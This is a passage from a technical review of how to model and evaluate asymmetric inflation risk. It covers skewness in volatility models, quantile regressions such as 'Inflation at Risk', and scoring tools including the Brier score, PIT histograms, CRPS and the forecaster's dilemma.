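Caldara, Scotti and Zhong instead let the shocks to the level and to volatility in the same quarter be correlated. In an extreme case, the standard deviation would be 2 whenever inflation turned out above 2% and 1 whenever it turned out below. Each volatility would still occur half the time, and the chance of on-target inflation would still be 53%, as in the even mixture. But the chance of inflation above 4% would rise from 9.1% to 15.9%, and the chance of deflation would fall from 9.1% to 2.3%.

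They also worked out which ingredients produce skewness at which horizon, leaving aside uncertainty about the parameters:

| Ingredient | One quarter ahead | Further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent level, constant volatility | Symmetrical | Symmetrical |
| Random volatility, unrelated to the level | Symmetrical, fat-tailed | Symmetrical, fat-tailed |
| Level affects volatility a quarter later, or the reverse | Symmetrical | Skewed |
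| Correlated shocks in the same quarter | Skewed | Skewed |

If high inflation raises volatility in the following quarter, the effect on the shape of the forecast distribution takes two quarters to appear. An upward surprise next quarter raises both expected inflation and volatility for the quarter after, the former because inflation is persistent. A downward surprise lowers both. High-inflation paths therefore spread out more than low-inflation paths, which gives the distribution two quarters ahead a long upper tail.

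Models with correlated shocks produce the same degree of skewness one quarter ahead in every quarter, because current volatility stretches the whole distribution without changing its shape. Unless its parameters change, such a model cannot produce next-quarter risks that tilt towards deflation in 2009 and towards high inflation in 2022. At longer horizons the skewness can vary. During the 1973–75 recession, 65% of the distance between the 10% and 90% quantiles of one such model's year-ahead growth forecast lay below the median.

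Carriero and colleagues used a related model in which one common volatility factor depends on economic conditions in the previous quarter and enters the equations for all five variables. They tested the simulated forecasts for symmetry at each date. One quarter ahead, the test rejected symmetry on 7% of dates for growth and 37% for inflation. A year ahead, the figures were 19% and 53%. If the forecasts were symmetric, the test would reject about 5% of the time by chance. The test used only the model's own draws, so it shows that the inflation forecasts were skewed but not whether the skew was accurate. The researchers' simpler model, without the common factor, fitted the data better over the whole sample.

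The most direct method is to give the shocks a skewed distribution whose skewness changes over time, much as volatility does. The forecast distribution can then be skewed in either direction, even one quarter ahead, without any change in its mean or variance. *The taming of the skew* (2025), a study of asymmetric inflation risk and monetary policy, estimates this changing skewness for the United States and finds that it was persistently negative from the mid-1990s, then strongly positive in the surge after the pandemic, at levels comparable to the early 1970s. The method adds another hidden series that is hard to estimate. Every quarter's surprise gives information about volatility, whatever its sign, but information about skewness comes mostly from large surprises, which are rare, and a forecaster needs enough of them to tell whether they fall more often on one side.

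## How quantile models shape the tails

A stochastic-volatility model derives its 5% and 95% quantiles from the same mean and volatility, so a jump in volatility widens both tails. Quantile models estimate the two quantiles separately, so the chance of deflation can rise while the chance of excessive inflation stays the same.

### A loss function for quantiles

The mean of a set of numbers is the value q with the smallest total squared distance to them. A quantile minimises a different total. For the quantile with probability p, each outcome y adds:

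- p × (y − q) if y is above q
- (1 − p) × (q − y) if y is below q

For the 5% quantile, each point of distance costs 0.95 when the outcome is below q and only 0.05 when it is above.

The next table finds the 30% quantile of four inflation rates: 0%, 1%, 2% and 7%.

| Trial value of q | Cost of outcomes below q | Cost of outcomes above q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 × (1 + 2 + 7) = 3.0 | 3.0 |
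| 1 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × (1 + 6) = 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 × (2 + 1) = 2.1 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 3.6 |

The total is lowest at q = 1. Raising q adds 0.7 per point to the total for each outcome below q and subtracts 0.3 for each outcome above it. Between 0 and 1, one outcome is below q and three are above, so raising q adds 0.7 and subtracts 0.9, and the total falls. Between 1 and 2, two outcomes are on each side, so raising q adds 1.4 and subtracts 0.6, and the total rises. With many outcomes, the two effects balance when the share of outcomes below q is p, which is what defines a quantile.

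If the highest rate were 70% instead of 7%, the mean would rise from 2.5% to 18.25%, but the 30% quantile would still be 1%, because it depends only on whether that outcome lies above q, not on how far above.

### A Phillips curve for each quantile

Quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, replaces the single value q with an equation, a + bx, where x is a predictor. The forecaster picks the a and b with the lowest total loss over past quarters, then repeats this for each value of p. Each value of p has its own slope, so a predictor can move the 5% quantile without moving the 95% quantile.

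López-Salido and Loria (2021), in *Inflation at Risk*, applied the method to the Phillips curve, the textbook relationship between unemployment and inflation. Their equation for quantile p of US core inflation over the next year is:

Q(p) = μ + (1 − λ)π* + λπᵉ + θ(u − u*) + γr + δs

Here π* is average inflation over the past year, πᵉ is long-term expected inflation, and u − u* is the gap between unemployment and its natural rate. The variable r reflects the relative price of imports or oil, and s is the credit spread, the extra interest firms pay compared with the government. All the coefficients can differ across quantiles, but λ is always between 0 and 1.

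With monthly data from 2000 to 2019, they estimated these effects, in percentage points of inflation:

| Effect of a one-point rise in | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit spread | −0.33 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Unemployment gap | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.05 |

Suppose the three quantiles are 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.8%, and the credit spread rises by three points. The quantiles fall to about 0.2%, 1.6% and 2.4%. If we fit half a normal curve to each side of the median, the chance of deflation rises from less than 0.1% to 7%. If the whole distribution had simply moved down with the median, the chance would have risen only to 0.4%.

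López-Salido and Loria attribute the asymmetry to firms cutting prices disproportionately when credit is tight. They cite research suggesting that firms short of cash instead avoid price cuts to protect their revenue, but argue that the other firms' price cuts dominate.

The asymmetry also appears in data from 1995 to 2007, so it does not come only from the Great Recession. A model that switches between regimes of low, moderate and high inflation gives the same slope of −0.33 in the low regime. This adds only limited support, because the model uses the same data and its low regime consists largely of the months that determine the 10% quantile. Inflation options offer more independent evidence. When credit spreads were wider, option prices implied a higher probability of inflation below 1%, and the relationship weakened at higher thresholds.

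But the asymmetry was smaller for core PCE inflation, which is based on another US price index, and in the euro area wider spreads lowered all the quantiles by similar amounts. The journal version, Lopez-Salido and Loria's *Inflation at risk* (2024), extends the analysis to a panel of OECD countries and the pandemic, and finds that financial conditions have a nonlinear effect.

Pal (2026), in *Inflation Dynamics Beyond the Mean*, objects that models of this kind usually hold their coefficients constant within each estimation period. López-Salido and Loria's own estimates suggest that this matters. Past inflation clearly influenced US inflation between 1973 and 1999, but from 2000 long-term expectations had completely replaced it as an influence.

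### Nineteen drifting levels

Pfarrhofer's model allows for change over time but has no predictors at all. It is a quantile version of the unobserved-component model, with a separate drifting level for each of 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95% in steps of five:

- inflation: πₜ = αₜ(p) + εₜ, where the error εₜ has probability p of being negative
- level: αₜ(p) = αₜ₋₁(p) + ηₜ, where the step ηₜ is normal with variance ωₜ(p)

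The level αₜ(p) is the quantile itself. Each level is as likely to step up as down, so its mean forecast at every horizon is today's level. The distribution built from these forecasts therefore doesn't widen with the horizon, while the stochastic-volatility model's distribution does.

The asymmetric Laplace distribution that Pfarrhofer assigns to the errors has the density:

f(ε) = (p(1 − p)/σ) × exp(−loss(ε)/σ)

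Here σ is a scale parameter and loss(ε) is the quantile loss. The density is highest where the loss is lowest, so apart from the influence of the priors, the most probable level is the one that minimises the total loss.

The density has a kink at zero, which rules out the standard methods for estimating drifting levels. A known trick gets round this by writing the error as a mixture of normal distributions:

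ε = θv + τ√(σv) × u, with θ = (1 − 2p)/(p(1 − p)) and τ² = 2/(p(1 − p))

Here u is standard normal, and v is an exponential random variable with mean σ. If v were known, inflation minus θv would be normal, with mean αₜ(p) and variance τ²σv. Since v is unknown, the computer alternates between three steps:

1. Take the current value of v for each quarter as given, and draw a whole path for the level using the standard methods for normal models.
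2. Take that path as given, and draw a new v for each quarter. Quarters with inflation far from the level tend to get a large v.
3. Draw new values for the scale and for the variances of the steps, then return to step 1.

A large v means a large variance, so a distant outcome gets little weight in the next round. On average the weight is inversely proportional to the distance, so an outcome twice as far from the level gets half the weight and its total pull on the level stays the same. After allowing for the shift θv, every outcome below the 5% level pulls it down with a force of 0.95/σ, and every outcome above pulls it up with 0.05/σ.

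How far the level moves in response depends on the step variance ωₜ(p). If this variance were the same in every quarter, the level would be either too restless in calm periods or too slow when inflation changed abruptly. One of Pfarrhofer's alternatives is the horseshoe prior:

ωₜ = λ²φₜ²

The factor λ sets the overall amount of movement, and φₜ adjusts it quarter by quarter. Both have a half-Cauchy distribution, which puts a lot of probability near zero but has a very fat tail. There is a 6% chance that φₜ is below 0.1 and a 6% chance that it is above 10, so a typical step can be a hundred times as large in one quarter as in another. A dynamic version makes the variance persistent, so calm quarters tend to follow calm quarters.

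Under this prior, the estimated median for the United Kingdom drifts up to a peak around 1975, drops abruptly around 1980 and 1992, and hardly moves between 1981 and 1990 or after 1995.

### Why one tail can move without the other

The lowest quarterly inflation rate in Pfarrhofer's US data is −9.3%, annualized. In the quantile model with a fixed scale, a quarter like that lowers the estimated 5% quantile no more than any other outcome below that quantile. It affects the estimated 95% quantile the same way as an ordinary quarter with 2% inflation, since both rates are below that quantile.

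The table adds a third case to the earlier example of a sudden fall in prices. In the last row, the median and the lower tail are the same as when both tails widen, but the 95% quantile stays at its old value of 3.64%.

| | Below 0% | Above 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fall in prices | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| After it, both tails wider | 22.7% | 10.6% |
| After it, only the lower tail wider | 22.7% | 2.8% |

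In Pfarrhofer's US estimates for the Great Recession, the fixed-scale quantile model showed a higher risk of deflation and a fairly steady upper tail, whereas both tails widened in the stochastic-volatility model. Early in the sample, the quantile models showed mainly a risk of high inflation, while the stochastic-volatility model gave high and low inflation about equal probabilities. These estimates use the full sample to 2020, so they could not have been produced as forecasts at the time.

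Because extreme outcomes have limited influence, the outer quantiles also adjust slowly, especially when moving back after an extreme outcome. Suppose the 5% quantile fell by 0.95 points after each quarter with inflation below it and rose by 0.05 points after every other quarter. It would then take 19 ordinary quarters to reverse one fall. Pfarrhofer's quantiles can move faster because his prior allows for breaks, but ordinary quarters still move an outer quantile back only weakly.

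In another version of his model, the scale σ also changes over time, with its logarithm following a random walk. Each outcome's pull is inversely proportional to σ, so a very distant outcome weakens its own pull by raising the estimated scale. This version therefore treats as noise some of what the fixed-scale version shows as movement in the quantile.

The changing scale usually made the quantiles much smoother. In the euro area, the lower tail did not move until around 2005. In the United Kingdom, the fixed-scale estimates were much noisier during the high inflation of the late 1970s, while the changing-scale ones looked rather like those from the stochastic-volatility model.

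Smoother quantiles also tend to respond late. In the year-ahead forecasts, the centre of the distribution often shifted later and by less in models with a changing scale. For the United States in the mid-1980s, these forecasts still had a long upper tail, although the worst of the inflation was over. Pfarrhofer interprets this as a substantial risk of higher inflation. That may be right, since few people could be sure then that inflation was under control, but upper quantiles that were slow to come down could also explain the long tail.

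### Adding money and credit, and combining forecasts

In *The time-varying evolution of inflation risks*, Korobilis, Landau and colleagues (2021) combined drifting coefficients with predictors. In their main model, each quantile of euro-area core inflation depends on the two latest inflation rates and one financial indicator. They tried 19 indicators one at a time, including measures of money and credit, interest-rate spreads, share prices and house prices.

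If a constant and three slopes can change every quarter, 120 quarters of data leave 480 unknown values to estimate for each quantile, four times the number of observations. Korobilis and colleagues wrote each coefficient as its starting value plus all its changes so far, and used a horseshoe prior to pull most of those changes towards zero.

Credit growth tended to have positive coefficients, which the paper links to looser financial constraints on firms and households. The ratio of M1 (cash and overnight deposits) to GDP tended to have negative coefficients, perhaps because people hold more money and postpone spending when they are uncertain. Such measures of money and credit often predicted the tails better than the spreads that López-Salido and Loria emphasise.

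Korobilis and colleagues also found that a changing scale consistently worsened their euro-area results, and they attribute this to the short sample. In Pfarrhofer's euro-area forecasts, a changing scale helped at horizons of one and three years. The results may differ because drifting slopes and predictors leave less for a changing scale to explain.

With so many versions available, a forecaster may prefer to combine several. Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk*, do this separately for each quantile:

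combined quantile = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is one model's forecast of the quantile, and the weights w drift over time. The method is itself a quantile regression with asymmetric Laplace errors, and its predictors are other models' forecasts. A model can therefore have a large weight in the lower tail and a small one in the upper tail.

The weights need not be positive or add up to one. If one model puts the 5% quantile at 0.2% and another puts it at −0.6%, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 (with w₀ at zero) give −0.04%. Weights of 1.3 and −0.3 give 0.44%, which is higher than either forecast. A negative weight can make sense if one model's errors help to correct another's.

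Kobayashi and colleagues combined four models of US inflation. The simplest used only the previous inflation rate, and the most elaborate added long-term expectations, unemployment, import prices and further lags. The most elaborate model and the one using only past inflation and expectations had positive weights for most or all of the period, while the other two had negative or near-zero weights. The 95% intervals around the combined quantiles were much wider than those of the individual models because they also reflect uncertainty about the weights.

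The US test ended in 2019, before the surge in inflation, but Kobayashi and colleagues also tested a multi-country version on GDP growth in 18 countries up to 2023. That version links the countries' weights through common factors, and it performed much better during the pandemic than the version that treats each country separately.

### Few observations and a false likelihood

All these models must estimate the outer quantiles from very few extreme outcomes. Pfarrhofer's first estimation sample for his forecasts covers 50 quarters, in which only two or three outcomes should fall below the 5% quantile. Even with 100 independent quarters from the normal example, estimating the 5% quantile directly gives a standard error of about 0.32 points, compared with 0.23 when the quantile is calculated from the estimated mean and standard deviation. Drifting levels make estimation harder because old observations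 are then less informative.

Korobilis and colleagues accept this point, which is why they consider shrinkage essential in quantile regression even with few predictors. Shrinkage reduces the noise, but if an outer quantile doesn't move for years, the risk may have been stable or there may have been too few extreme outcomes to move the estimate. Either could explain why the lower tail for the euro area did not move before 2005, since Pfarrhofer's data for the region begin only in 1990.

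The asymmetric Laplace likelihood is also a false description of inflation. The equation for the 5% quantile assumes errors with a long upper tail, while the equation for the 95% quantile assumes errors with a long lower tail, and the same inflation rates cannot have both. In the normal example with a standard deviation of 1.5, outcomes below the 5% quantile are on average 0.63 points below it, but the best-fitting asymmetric Laplace implies only 0.16 points. Using the likelihood to judge how severe a deflation might be would therefore badly underestimate its severity.

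The usual reply is that the likelihood is only a device for minimising the quantile loss, and that the minimum is in the right place whatever the true distribution. Korobilis and colleagues tested how well the device works on simulated data with eight different error shapes, using 500 datasets of 200 observations for each. They estimated two drifting slopes with the quantile model and with a stochastic-volatility model that assumes normal errors:

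| Shape of the true errors | Squared error, quantile model | Squared error, normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Skewed | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Three peaks | 0.06 to 0.09 | 1.03 |

The models did about equally well with two symmetrical, fat-tailed error distributions. The simulations show that the quantile model handles oddly shaped errors, but the true slopes were the same at every quantile, so how well it detects a predictor that affects only one tail remains untested.

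The uncertainty around the estimated quantiles is harder to defend. Wu and Narisetty found that the asymmetric Laplace likelihood gives invalid variances for the estimates. Pfarrhofer cites this finding and replies that he needs only point estimates. That would be enough for a model with fixed coefficients and plenty of data, but when levels drift, the choice of likelihood affects the point estimates too, because the scale σ also determines how much weight each outcome gets relative to the prior, and so how fast the quantiles move. Kobayashi and colleagues can't make the same argument for the 95% intervals around their combined quantiles, which are based on the same likelihood.

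## Measures for checking probabilities against outcomes

If one model gives a 9% chance of deflation next quarter and another gives 20%, the quarter's outcome won't show which was right, because both models allow for either outcome. Only a long series of forecasts and outcomes can show which model's probabilities are more accurate, and the answer can depend on the measure used to compare the models.

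### Stated probabilities and observed frequencies

The simplest check concerns a single event, such as deflation, coded 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't, as in distribution regression. The forecaster groups the forecasts by stated probability and calculates the share of ones in each group. Forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match these shares. A reliability diagram plots the shares against the stated probabilities. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points below it mean that the stated probabilities were too high.

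A model rarely produces exactly the same probability twice, so forecasters usually group the probabilities into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10% to 20%. The choice of bins can greatly change the resulting reliability diagram. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew the diagram for 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three versions looked drastically different.

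Their alternative needs no preset bins. It assumes only that the frequency of the event should not fall as the stated probability rises, and it uses isotonic regression, the averaging method already described for probabilities that are out of order. Suppose a forecaster gave deflation a chance of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% in five quarters, and the outcomes were 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. Deflation occurred at 5% but not at 10% or 20%, so the method pools those three quarters and gives each a frequency of one third. The result is 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1. The flat stretch from 5% to 20% acts as a bin, but the data determine where it begins and ends. The European weather centre's forecasts for Niamey had one flat stretch between 17% and 38%, where it rained only 12.5% of the time.

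A diagram based on five quarters would mean very little, so Dimitriadis and colleagues add a consistency band. For small samples, they assume that the stated probabilities are right, simulate new outcomes from them, redraw the curve, and repeat this many times. The band contains the middle 90% of the simulated curves at each stated probability. An observed curve that leaves the band is evidence of miscalibration. The bands treat the forecast occasions as independent, or at least interchangeable, which is often untrue of inflation.

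### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability p as (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 9.1% chance of deflation scores 0.008 if prices do not fall and 0.826 if they do. Forecasters average the score over many occasions, and a lower average is better.

Squaring the difference between p and y makes the Brier score proper, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 9.1% expects a score of 0.083 if they state 9.1% and 0.091 if they state zero. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, they would expect about 0.17 for stating 9.1% and 0.09 for stating zero, so they would do better by denying the risk. Counting how often the forecast was on the right side of 50% is also a poor measure for rare events, because it treats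 stated chances of 9% and 40% alike.

The average Brier score has three parts. If nₖ of the n forecasts stated the probability pₖ, the event followed a share fₖ of them, and its overall frequency was f, then:

average Brier score = (1/n) Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − (1/n) Σ nₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first part measures miscalibration. The second, resolution, lowers the score when the event is much more frequent after some forecasts than after others. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the base rate f, so it is the same for all forecasters.

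Suppose inflation exceeds 3% in four of ten quarters. One forecaster always gives this a 40% probability. A second gives it 20% in five quarters, one of which has inflation above 3%, and 60% in the other five, three of which do. A third splits the quarters the same way but gives probabilities of 10% and 90%.

| Stated probabilities | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
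| Always 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 20% or 60% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless, because a constant 40% doesn't show which quarters are risky, and replacing it with another number wouldn't help. The third has the worst score but may be more useful, since a user who discovers the overconfidence can replace 10% with 20% and 90% with 60%.

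The European weather centre's forecasts for Niamey had the same problem as the third forecaster's. Their Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always stating the base rate. They had more resolution than a reference forecast built from past rainfall (0.044 against 0.032) but much more miscalibration (0.066 against 0.022).

This formula is exact only when the forecasts take a limited number of distinct values. For probabilities that vary continuously, Dimitriadis and colleagues replace each stated probability with its pooled frequency from isotonic regression and score the forecasts again. Miscalibration is how much the score improves after this replacement, and resolution is how much better the replaced forecasts score than a constant forecast of the base rate. Neither can be negative, and the decomposition is always exact. In small samples, however, pooling also fits chance patterns,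 so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually show some miscalibration.

### Near-zero probabilities and several bands

The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It ranks the three forecasters in the table the same way, at 0.67, 0.59 and 0.76. The two scores differ most when an event happens after the forecaster has almost ruled it out:

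| Stated chance of an event that happens | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

This severity makes sense if a false assurance could be disastrous, but it means a single forecast can dominate the average. It also causes a practical problem when probabilities come from simulation. If none of 3,000 independent draws is below zero, the estimated chance of deflation is 0%, although a true chance of 0.1% would produce that result about one time in twenty. The Brier score penalizes such zeros less heavily when deflation does occur.

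With more than two bands, a score should also reflect how far the forecast was from the outcome. Suppose inflation turns out above 3%. One forecaster gave a probability of 10% to inflation below 1%, 60% to inflation from 1% to 3%, and 30% to inflation above 3%. Another gave the same bands 60%, 10% and 30%. Their logarithmic scores are equal because both gave 30% to the right band, but the second forecaster gave the most probability to the band farthest from the outcome.

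The ranked probability score reflects the difference because it adds the Brier scores for inflation being at or below each threshold, 1% and 3%. Inflation was above 3%, so both outcomes are 0. The first forecaster scores 0.1² + 0.7² = 0.50 and the second scores 0.6² + 0.7² = 0.85.

### The probability integral transform

Another approach checks the whole predictive distribution at once, using the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the predictive CDF evaluated at the outcome, F(y). Under the normal forecast with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5, inflation of 4% has a PIT of 0.909, because the forecast gave a 90.9% chance to inflation at or below 4%.

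If the predictive distributions are right, the PITs are uniform, meaning spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a continuous distribution, this follows because F(Y) is at or below u exactly when Y is at or below the u quantile, an event with probability u. Forecasts that differ every quarter can therefore be checked together. Murray Rosenblatt described the transform in 1952, and Diebold, Gunther and Tay made it popular among economists in 1998.

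A histogram of the PITs shows what kind of error the forecaster is making. If the stated standard deviation is 1.5 but the true one is 1, each outer tenth of the histogram will contain only 2.7% of outcomes, and each of the two middle tenths about 15%. If the stated standard deviation is 1 but the true one is 1.5, the stated distribution is too narrow and the histogram is U-shaped, with about 20% of outcomes in each outer tenth. A histogram that rises to the right means that inflation tends to be higher than forecast.

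Even when the forecast is correct, some bars will be too tall or too short by chance. With 80 independent quarters and ten bars, each bar should contain about 8 outcomes, and any given bar will contain between 3 and 13 of them 96% of the time. Across all ten bars, though, at least one will fall outside that range in about a third of cases. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, the range has to be widened to between 1 and 15.

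Ranges that allow for all the bars together are called simultaneous bands. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (2021) constructs them for the cumulative curve of the PITs, which avoids having to choose the bars. *Simultaneous inference bands for the PIT histogram* (Demetrescu, Kießner and Knüppel, Bundesbank discussion paper, 2026) addresses the histogram, which is the version most forecasters show.

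Formal tests can also check for particular errors. Many convert each PIT to the corresponding standard normal value, so that 0.909 becomes 1.33, then test whether the results have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the example with the overly wide forecast, the variance would be 0.44.

One-quarter-ahead PITs should also be independent if the forecasts use all the information in past inflation. At longer horizons they are normally correlated, even for a perfect forecaster, because a surprise in March affects the errors of both a January forecast for July and a February forecast for August. Knüppel (2011), in *Evaluating the calibration of multi-step-ahead density forecasts using raw moments*, designed a test that allows for this correlation and uses the averages of the transformed PITs and of their powers.

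Estimating the predictive distribution also complicates testing. Ganics and Puig Codina offer a simpler framework in *Simple Tests for the Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities* for testing forecasts from models that forecasters repeatedly re-estimate, using either all past data or a moving window. When the predictive distribution is a finite sample, such as a set of past outcomes, the probability integral transform (PIT) is a percentile within that sample. Lis (2026) finds in *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* that treating these percentiles as independent uniform draws can distort the tests.

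### A flat histogram with the wrong chance of deflation

Uniform PITs do not guarantee that the stated chance of deflation is right. The PIT gives the outcome's position in the predictive distribution for its quarter, and the lowest tenth of that distribution may mean deflation in one quarter and inflation of 1.5% in another. Errors in quarters when deflation is likely can therefore cancel errors in other quarters when the PITs are combined in a histogram.

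Suppose a forecaster predicts inflation for 100 quarters with a weak economy and 100 with a strong one. In the weak quarters, the 10% quantile of the forecast is 0%, so the stated chance of deflation is 10%. In the strong quarters, the 10% quantile is 1.5%, and the stated chance of deflation is 1%.

| | Weak quarters | Strong quarters | All quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stated chance of deflation | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
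| Outcomes in the lowest tenth | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Quarters with deflation | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The lowest tenth of the histogram contains 20 of the 200 outcomes, as it should. If the other outcomes are spread evenly across the remaining tenths, the histogram is flat. Yet deflation followed 20% of the forecasts that gave it a 10% chance, and overall it occurred nearly twice as often as the average forecast probability implied. A reliability diagram for deflation would show the error, as would separate histograms for weak and strong quarters.

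Forecasts are marginally calibrated if the average stated probability matches the overall frequency at every threshold. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) notes that neither marginal calibration nor uniform PITs implies the other. Marginal calibration, like uniform PITs, does not ensure that each stated probability matches how often the event happens when that probability is given. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) illustrates this with forecasts made from a small random sample of the right distribution. If a computer takes ten draws from a distribution with a 9.1% chance of deflation, it will report a chance of 0% in 38% of quarters and 20% or more in some others. The reported chances are right on average, but the actual chance of deflation is 9.1% whichever one the computer reports.

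The strongest standard in their hierarchy is auto-calibration, which requires that, among all the occasions with a given predictive distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. This is hard to check because a model may never produce the same distribution twice. For a single yes-or-no event, the forecast is one probability, so a reliability diagram can check auto-calibration directly. Scenario probabilities are therefore worth testing themselves, even when the distribution behind them has passed a PIT test.

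According to *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023), forecasts have uniform PITs, under some technical conditions, if they are calibrated at every threshold when outcomes are grouped by the stated probability at that threshold. Forecasts can have uniform PITs without being calibrated in this way, as the 200 quarters show.

PITs can also be uniform when the forecasts contain little information. A forecaster who gives the long-run distribution of inflation every quarter will have uniform PITs over a long enough period, just as the constant 40% was calibrated. In 2007 Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery gave an example in which PIT checks couldn't distinguish the ideal forecast from several rivals, and proposed also comparing forecasts by sharpness, meaning how concentrated the distributions are. Wallis objects in *Evaluating density forecasts* that the example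 has unrealistic features. Inflation is persistent, so the PITs of a constant forecast would be low for several quarters and then high for several quarters, which a test of independence could detect. The test would be less useful against a forecaster who used past inflation well but ignored everything else.

### Scores for quantiles and whole distributions

The quantile score evaluates a quantile forecast against its outcome using the quantile loss, the penalty that quantile regression minimises. The score is proper for the quantile, so it suits models that produce quantiles directly. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends the pooling method to reliability diagrams for quantiles, so a forecaster can compare the stated 5% quantile with the level that 5% of outcomes fell below after similar forecasts.

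The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the ranked probability score from a few thresholds to all of them. It is the Brier score for inflation at or below z, added up over every value of z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is also twice the average quantile score over all quantiles from 0 to 100%. For the normal forecast with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5, the CRPS is 0.35 if inflation turns out to be 2% and 1.28 if it is 0%. For a point forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so the scores of point and distribution forecasts are comparable in percentage points.

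Because the CRPS covers every threshold, a model can have the better CRPS and still give a worse chance of deflation. Suppose inflation follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5, so the true chance of deflation is 9.1%. Model A has the correct mean but a standard deviation of 1, while Model B has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.875. Model A has the better (lower) expected CRPS, 0.87 compared with 0.90, but it puts the chance of deflation at only 2.3%, while Model B gives the correct 9.1%.

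| | Truth | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of deflation | 9.1% | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| Expected CRPS | 0.846 | 0.874 | 0.899 |
| Expected Brier score for deflation | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.083 |

Model A has the better CRPS because it is closer to the true distribution around the centre, where the score accumulates fastest. Even for the true distribution, thresholds below zero contribute only about 7% of the expected CRPS. A central bank that chose its model by the CRPS would pick A and estimate the risk of deflation at a quarter of its true size.

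One remedy is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which multiplies the squared difference in the integral by a weight w(z). If the weight were 1 for z at or below 0% and 0 elsewhere, for example, model B would score better. In a sum over thresholds, a weight of 1 at a single threshold and 0 at all others leaves only the Brier score for that event. Forecasters can also weight the quantile scores to emphasise one tail or both.

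Weighting a score towards the tail discards most of the data. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated comparisons between forecasts and found that weighted scores did not consistently identify the better one more often than unweighted scores did. If the threshold is so extreme that no outcome passes it, the weighted CRPS automatically favours the forecast with the thinner tail. In one simulation with 100 observations, the true distribution had a fat upper tail, yet raising the threshold made the test more likely to favour the thin-tailed forecast.

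The unweighted logarithmic score does well for a theoretical reason. When one of two forecast distributions is the true one, the most powerful test compares the probability densities that each gave to all the outcomes, which is almost the same as comparing their logarithmic scores. This is a strong argument for using the score to judge which whole distribution is closer to the truth. The argument is weaker when both models are wrong and the decision depends only on the chance of deflation (inflation below 0%), because the model with the better logarithmic score may still estimate that chance less accurately.

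### Judging only the disasters

Judging forecasters only on how well they predicted crises favors those who always predict one. Suppose prices fall in 4 of 80 quarters. In those four quarters, an alarmist who always gives deflation a 90% chance has a Brier score of 0.01, while someone who always gives the true base rate of 5% scores 0.90 (lower is better). Over all 80 quarters, the alarmist scores 0.77 and the base-rate forecaster 0.05.

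Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. In their simulation, an ideal forecaster knows part of what determines each outcome, and an extremist takes the ideal forecast and adds 2.5 to it every time. (The outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, so this is a huge bias.) The average CRPS was:

| | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal forecast | 0.46 | 0.96 |
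| Ideal forecast plus 2.5 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The ideal forecast does worse in the second column because very high outcomes usually involve a surprise nobody could have foreseen. The problem disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, but inflation rarely is.

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal with forecasts of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model with changing coefficients and volatility had a better CRPS one quarter ahead than a simple model with constant ones (0.143 against 0.167). When they kept only quarters with inflation above 0.98%, or about 3.9% at an annual rate, the simple model looked better (0.214 against 0.236). The same selection made all four of their models look worse at forecasting the current quarter than a year ahead, which is hardly plausible.

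The selection also changes forecasters' incentives. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that if forecasts are checked only after something goes wrong, forecasters who exaggerate the risk go unpunished in quiet times and are praised after a disaster. A central bank that reviewed its inflation forecasts only after a surge in prices would give its staff an incentive to exaggerate the risk of high inflation.

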